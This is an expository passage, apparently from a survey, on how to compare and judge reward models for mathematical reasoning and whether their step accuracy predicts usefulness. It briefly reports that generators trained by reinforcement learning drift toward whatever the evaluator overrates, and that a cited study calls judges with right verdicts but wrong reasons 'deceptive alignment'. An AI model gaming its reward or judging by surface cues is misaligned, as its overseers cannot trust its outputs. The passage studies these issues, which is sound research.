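The first evaluator leads by 14 points on test A and trails by 4 on test B. Its average lead is 5 points, which is the better estimate of how much more useful source A is in general. The remaining 9 points are the advantage of being tested on familiar material, which raises the first evaluator's lead on test A (5 + 9 = 14) and lowers it on test B (5 − 9 = −4). Results from only one test would not be enough to separate these effects.

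The tester can also compare kinds of label by giving the solutions from each source both human and rollout labels, then training an evaluator on each combination of source and label. Two sources, two kinds of label and three random seeds make 12 training runs per base model. Li and colleagues needed about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs to train one PRM of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At that rate, the 12 runs would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, which a company or a large research group can afford but some testers cannot. Smaller base models and fewer solutions would reduce the computing time.

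The choice of threshold in step 4 depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Setting the threshold once and using it on every test source shows how the evaluator would behave on unfamiliar solutions. For comparing what the evaluators have learned, it is fairer to set a separate threshold for each source on held-out problems, because this removes the effects of differences in class share and leniency.

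### Comparisons without retraining

Often a tester has only the released models. The remaining steps of the protocol still apply, and they are enough to establish which model is better on a given test, but not why. For example, a tester may find that a PRM trained on human labels locates more errors on ProcessBench than one trained on rollout labels. This doesn't show that human labels are better if the models also differ in base model, amount of training data and generators.

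Researchers can still rule out some explanations for a difference in scores by giving the weaker model an advantage. Zheng and colleagues, for example, chose Skywork's threshold on the test collection itself. If the model still scores lower with a threshold chosen this way, the threshold is not the reason.

Another check is to compare the models on the kind of problems the weaker one was trained on. Math-Shepherd's PRM was trained on GSM8K problems and the PRM800K model was not, yet the PRM800K model leads on GSM8K by 68.2 to 47.9. Familiarity with the problems can't explain that lead, as it could if a model led only on material resembling its own training data.

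The tester can also repeat the comparison on subsets where neither model should have the suspected advantage, such as solutions by unrelated generators or problems published after both models were trained. If the lead stays about the same size, the suspected advantage probably contributed little to it. If the lead disappears, the tester should check how many cases remain before drawing a conclusion, because noise can hide a real difference in a small subset.

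## Whether step or outcome accuracy predicts usefulness

The evaluator that labels steps or solutions more accurately in a fair comparison on a test set is not necessarily more useful. Developers use evaluators to choose among finished solutions, guide a search through partial ones, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and these uses depend on different parts of the score distribution.

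### Which scores each use depends on

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n solutions to a problem, so it can often pick a wrong solution even if the evaluator rarely overrates one. Suppose an evaluator ranks solutions perfectly, except that it scores 1% of wrong solutions above every right one. Its within-problem AUC is 0.99. On a problem where 80% of samples are wrong, the chance of drawing at least one of these overrated solutions, and therefore picking a wrong one, is 6% with 8 samples, 40% with 64 and more than 99.9% with 1,024.

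In weighted voting, a single overrated solution rarely decides the result. Sun and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The correct answer for the hallway's length is 10 metres. The generator answered 36 in 139 samples and 10 in 99, so a plain majority vote would be wrong. But the OPRM's scores added up to 11.3 for the answer 36 and 23.7 for the answer 10, so the weighted vote was right.

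The solutions that answered 10 scored only 0.24 on average, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject more than half of them. The vote still succeeded because the solutions that answered 36 averaged 0.08. Weighted voting depends on right answers scoring higher on average rather than on a threshold that separates them from wrong ones.

A search over partial solutions needs accurate scores before there is an answer to check. In greedy search, the generator proposes several versions of the next step, and the search keeps the one with the highest score. It cannot return to a discarded step, so early mistakes matter most. If the evaluator picks a sound step 97% of the time, a ten-step solution will be entirely sound only 74% of the time. A sound step may also fail to bring the solution closer to an answer, so Zhang and colleagues consider value models, which predict later success, particularly suitable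 for search.

Reinforcement learning changes the solutions that the evaluator has to judge. Sun and colleagues show a generator's solutions to one problem before and after reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The problem is to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The generator wrote ordinary explanatory sentences before training and very short lines, most of them beginning with "So", afterwards. Both solutions fail to convert feet to inches and give 6 instead of 864. An evaluator that was accurate on the old style may be less accurate on the new one, and training pushes the generator towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

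### Re-ranking and training with the OPRM

Sun and colleagues judge evaluators mainly by re-ranking (best-of-n or weighted voting) rather than by step accuracy. They trained generators and evaluators on the three easier levels of MATH and tested them on all five. With step labels from PRM800K, the OPRM clearly beat both the ORM and the PRM at 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The ORM and the PRM performed about equally well, with the PRM slightly ahead on hard problems.

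In the balanced tests, the PRM scored 16 points higher than the ORM on steps and 8 points lower on outcomes, so neither accuracy alone predicted their near tie in re-ranking. The OPRM scored highest on outcomes and close to the highest on steps. This fits the idea that re-ranking depends on both abilities, but three evaluators are too few to establish it. The balanced tests may also have used versions trained on different difficulty levels.

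The OPRM's advantage did not carry over to the Math-Shepherd data, where adding answer-labelled examples brought no significant gain. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because Math-Shepherd's rollout labels already come from final answers.

They also compared an ORM with a PRM in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse solutions. They report two comparisons without explaining how they differ. In the first, the generator scored 29.2% with the ORM and 30.4% with the PRM. In the second, it scored 31.2% and 34.0%. If these are accuracies on MATH500, like the paper's main results, the gaps are 6 and 14 problems. The standard error of each gap is about 3 percentage points if the results are independent, so the PRM may have a useful advantage or none.

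The way the pairs were built could also explain the similar results. In the main DPO runs, each solution received a PRM score between 0 and 1, plus 1 if its final answer was right. A pair was kept only if the totals differed by more than 1, which requires one right answer, one wrong answer, and a higher PRM score for the solution with the right answer. The PRM could therefore remove pairs but could not change which solution was preferred. If the comparison with the ORM followed the same rule, neither evaluator could have made much difference.

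The PPO results are better evidence that a PRM can help in training. With questions from all five levels, rewards based on final answers alone led to 25.6% accuracy, while PRM rewards, combined with final answers for the easy questions only, led to 29.4%. For a generator trained on MetaMath, the corresponding results were 31.2% and 34.0%. All the reinforcement learning runs in that part of the paper used plain PRMs, so they don't show whether the OPRM's advantage would hold in training.

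Sun and colleagues warn that an evaluator that judges steps more accurately is not necessarily more helpful for generation. Their re-ranking results support this, since the PRM was much more accurate than the ORM on steps but had little advantage over it in re-ranking.

### Best-of-8 and ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues found a sharper conflict. They trained PRMs on different labels and used them to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem in seven benchmarks. A solution's score was the product of its step scores. On average, a majority vote among the eight solutions was right on 66.2% of problems, and at least one of the eight was right on 74.7%.

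| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, 860,000 newer solutions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same 860,000 solutions | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Without the Math-Shepherd row, the PRMs rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-n counting a selected solution as a success if its answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. A strict evaluator gives such solutions low scores and may select one with a wrong answer instead.

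The effect can be large on hard problems. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, about 52% of right answers come from faulty reasoning. Suppose only one of eight sampled solutions has the right answer. An evaluator that judges only final answers, and does so perfectly, always picks that solution. An evaluator that judges reasoning perfectly picks it if its reasoning is sound, but otherwise picks at random from eight flawed solutions, so it gets the right answer only about 55% of the time.

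However, the reversed order in the table is weak evidence for this mechanism. The PRM trained on the newer rollout labels scored 1.0 point higher than the one trained on human labels, and about 70% of that lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. Their accuracies there were 41.9% and 37.1%, a difference of about 13 problems out of 272. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data should also have benefited from tolerance, but it was the worst on both measures. All four PRMs did worse than a majority vote, so the table compares evaluators that were not useful in this setting.

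Zhang and colleagues tested tolerance more directly on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning. If every solution counts equally, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data from a Qwen base located the error in 4% of them, and the one trained on human labels did so in 33%. The two PRMs they released, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, located 56% and 66% of the errors. The paper's own averages count GSM8K's seven cases as much as Omni-MATH's 259, which raises Skywork-PRM-7B's score from 17% to 28%.

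The released PRMs also scored highest among PRMs in best-of-8 selection, at 67.6% and 69.3%. Tolerating faulty reasoning may help an evaluator in best-of-n selection, but it is not necessary for a good result.

When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score influences it most. Four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork-PRM-7B, each gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. The last step usually contains the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that PRMs developed for best-of-n have shifted towards judging outcomes.

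The pattern is real, but its cause is less certain. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from rollout labels, so its score on a wrong solution should often be lowest at the end, when no later step can correct the error. The labels could therefore produce the pattern even without tuning the PRM for best-of-n. To separate the two causes, a developer could train one PRM, choose one checkpoint for its best-of-n performance and another for how well it locates the first error, and compare where their lowest scores fall.

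An ORM is the clearest example of a model that selects answers well without high accuracy on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B had a ProcessBench F1 of 38.9, about half the 78.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. In best-of-8 selection, the ORM reached 68.9% accuracy and the PRM 69.3%. With 64 samples and a different mix of benchmarks, the ORM led by 60.5% to 59.2%, but without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the PRM would have led by about a point.

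The gain from step accuracy was also small in search, where it should matter more. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator and eight candidates per step, greedy search guided by the 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for best-of-8 with the ORM. Zhang and colleagues point out that both methods generate a similar amount of text and that greedy search can't backtrack. In the same search, Skywork-PRM-7B reached 62.2% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 63.5%, although their ProcessBench scores differ by 31 points.

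### Correlations between test scores and selection

Song and colleagues measured the relationship directly for seven released PRMs. They compared each model's PRMBench score with its accuracy in choosing among eight solutions by QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model. The correlation was −0.05 on a measure called Somers' D, which counts pairs of models:

Somers' D = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

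The rank correlation of −0.05 means that PRMBench and best-of-8 put 10 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order and 11 in opposite orders. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven models, 47.0, but chose a correct answer on 74.3% of problems in best-of-8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest score, 65.5, and chose a correct answer on 73.4%. Song and colleagues see this as a sign that PRMs miss faulty reasoning behind correct answers, a weakness a generator could learn to exploit.

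Their result does not rule out a moderate correlation. With seven models, a positive correlation is significant at the 5% level only if at least 18 of the 21 pairs of models are in the same order on both measures. The best-of-8 accuracies are also close together, between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could easily reverse the order of many pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' results for eleven PRMs are different. The table shows the correlation between average ProcessBench F1 and average best-of-8 accuracy, with and without the two PRMs that the team released. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

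| PRMs compared | Generator | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Without the released two | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| All eleven | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Without the released two | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 0.25 | −0.17 |

Most of the correlation comes from two models that are much better than the rest on ProcessBench. Very large differences in how well models locate the first error may therefore predict usefulness even if smaller differences do not. But the two models share a training method and a developer, so they provide little independent evidence. Aggregating step scores by taking their product also distorts the results, because it works poorly for PRMs trained on rollout labels and may hide how useful they could be.

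The controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues gives stronger support to the idea that test scores predict usefulness. They also used their PRMs to choose among solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on MATH500 was 45.4% with plain rollout labels, 47.2% with rollouts plus progress, about 48% with the contrastive reward and about 49% with the mixed method.

PRMBench ranks these four PRMs in the same order, while ProcessBench and the step AUC each put one pair in the wrong order. The AUCs are almost equal, so a developer looking at them would have had little reason to expect any difference. A random ranking of four models would match a given order one time in 24, and the gap between the best and the worst on MATH500 is only about 20 problems. Still, these results suggest that a step test predicts usefulness better when the evaluators differ only in their labels.

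### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An evaluator can judge correctly without identifying what makes a response good or bad. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models that compare two responses to a request, give their reasons and pick the better one. The requests cover general conversation, code, science and other areas, so the results apply only indirectly to steps in mathematics.

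Human experts had already compared the responses and explained their choices. The team measured how many of the experts' reasons each judge found:

1. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the team kept cases with three to seven of them.
2. The judge listed five reasons of its own.
3. Another language model matched the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single vague remark could not count several times.
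4. The score, called rationale consistency, was the average share of human reasons that the judge had found.

One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the experts preferred. o3's rationale included that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the game's name, and it matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini gave as reasons the better response's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters, and matched none. Across the whole test, the two models had similar outcome accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

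Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", although their test can't show an intention to deceive. The test is also a limited measure of sound judgement, because it gives no credit for a valid reason that the expert didn't mention. Even the best models found only about 40% of the human reasons.

Two judges were then trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so the judge needed to get both right. During training, both judges became about equally good at choosing the better response. But training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. With the verdict reward alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other also rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined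 reward, that share fell to almost zero.

Each judge then supplied rewards for training a language model. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the model trained with the other judge scored 62.0%. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

This is evidence that the quality of a judge's reasons can affect its usefulness in training, but outcome accuracy can still predict usefulness too. On two separate judging benchmarks, the combined-reward judge also chose the better response more often, averaging 84.6% compared with 80.3%. Outcome accuracy on unfamiliar cases therefore predicted which judge would be more useful, although outcome accuracy on the training data didn't distinguish them.

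Rewarding the judge only for good reasons, and not for its verdict, was not enough either. When Wang and colleagues did this, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

### Usefulness as the only test

Developers build evaluators for practical use, so there is a strong case for judging them by their results. A selection test includes the effects of the aggregation rule, the score distribution and a real generator's mistakes. It also doesn't measure abilities that make no difference to the results. If a developer only needs right answers from one generator, the ORM that did almost as well as the PRM in best-of-8 is a reasonable choice, whatever its step accuracy.

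A selection result depends on the evaluator, the generator and the selection method. On MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B beat a majority vote by 0.2 points when Zhang and colleagues used it to choose among solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. It beat a majority vote by 18.2 points when Song and colleagues used it on solutions by QwQ. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat a majority vote by 1.4 points on solutions by the 7-billion-parameter generator but trailed it by 0.3 points on solutions by the 72-billion-parameter one.

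The way a model is used to choose a solution can affect accuracy as much as which model is used. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, QwQ-32B-Preview, choose among eight solutions in two ways. When it judged every step and the solution with the highest share of steps judged correct was selected, accuracy was 65.3%. When it compared whole solutions in a knockout tournament, accuracy was 67.6%. A developer who tested only the first method would have concluded that the judge was worse than a majority vote.

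The more serious objection is that best-of-n scoring usually ignores faulty reasoning. This doesn't matter if users need only the answer and can verify it, but it does if students will learn from the solution, the task is a proof, or the selected solutions will become training data.

Testers could answer much of this objection by changing how they score selection. Suppose four of eight solutions have right answers, two with sound reasoning and two without. In ordinary best-of-8, an evaluator that recognises right answers but not sound reasoning scores 100%, and so does a perfect judge of reasoning. If experts read the selected solutions and count only sound ones as successes, the first evaluator scores 50% on average and the second still scores 100%. The experts would read at most one solution per problem for each evaluator, and they could skip any with a wrong answer.
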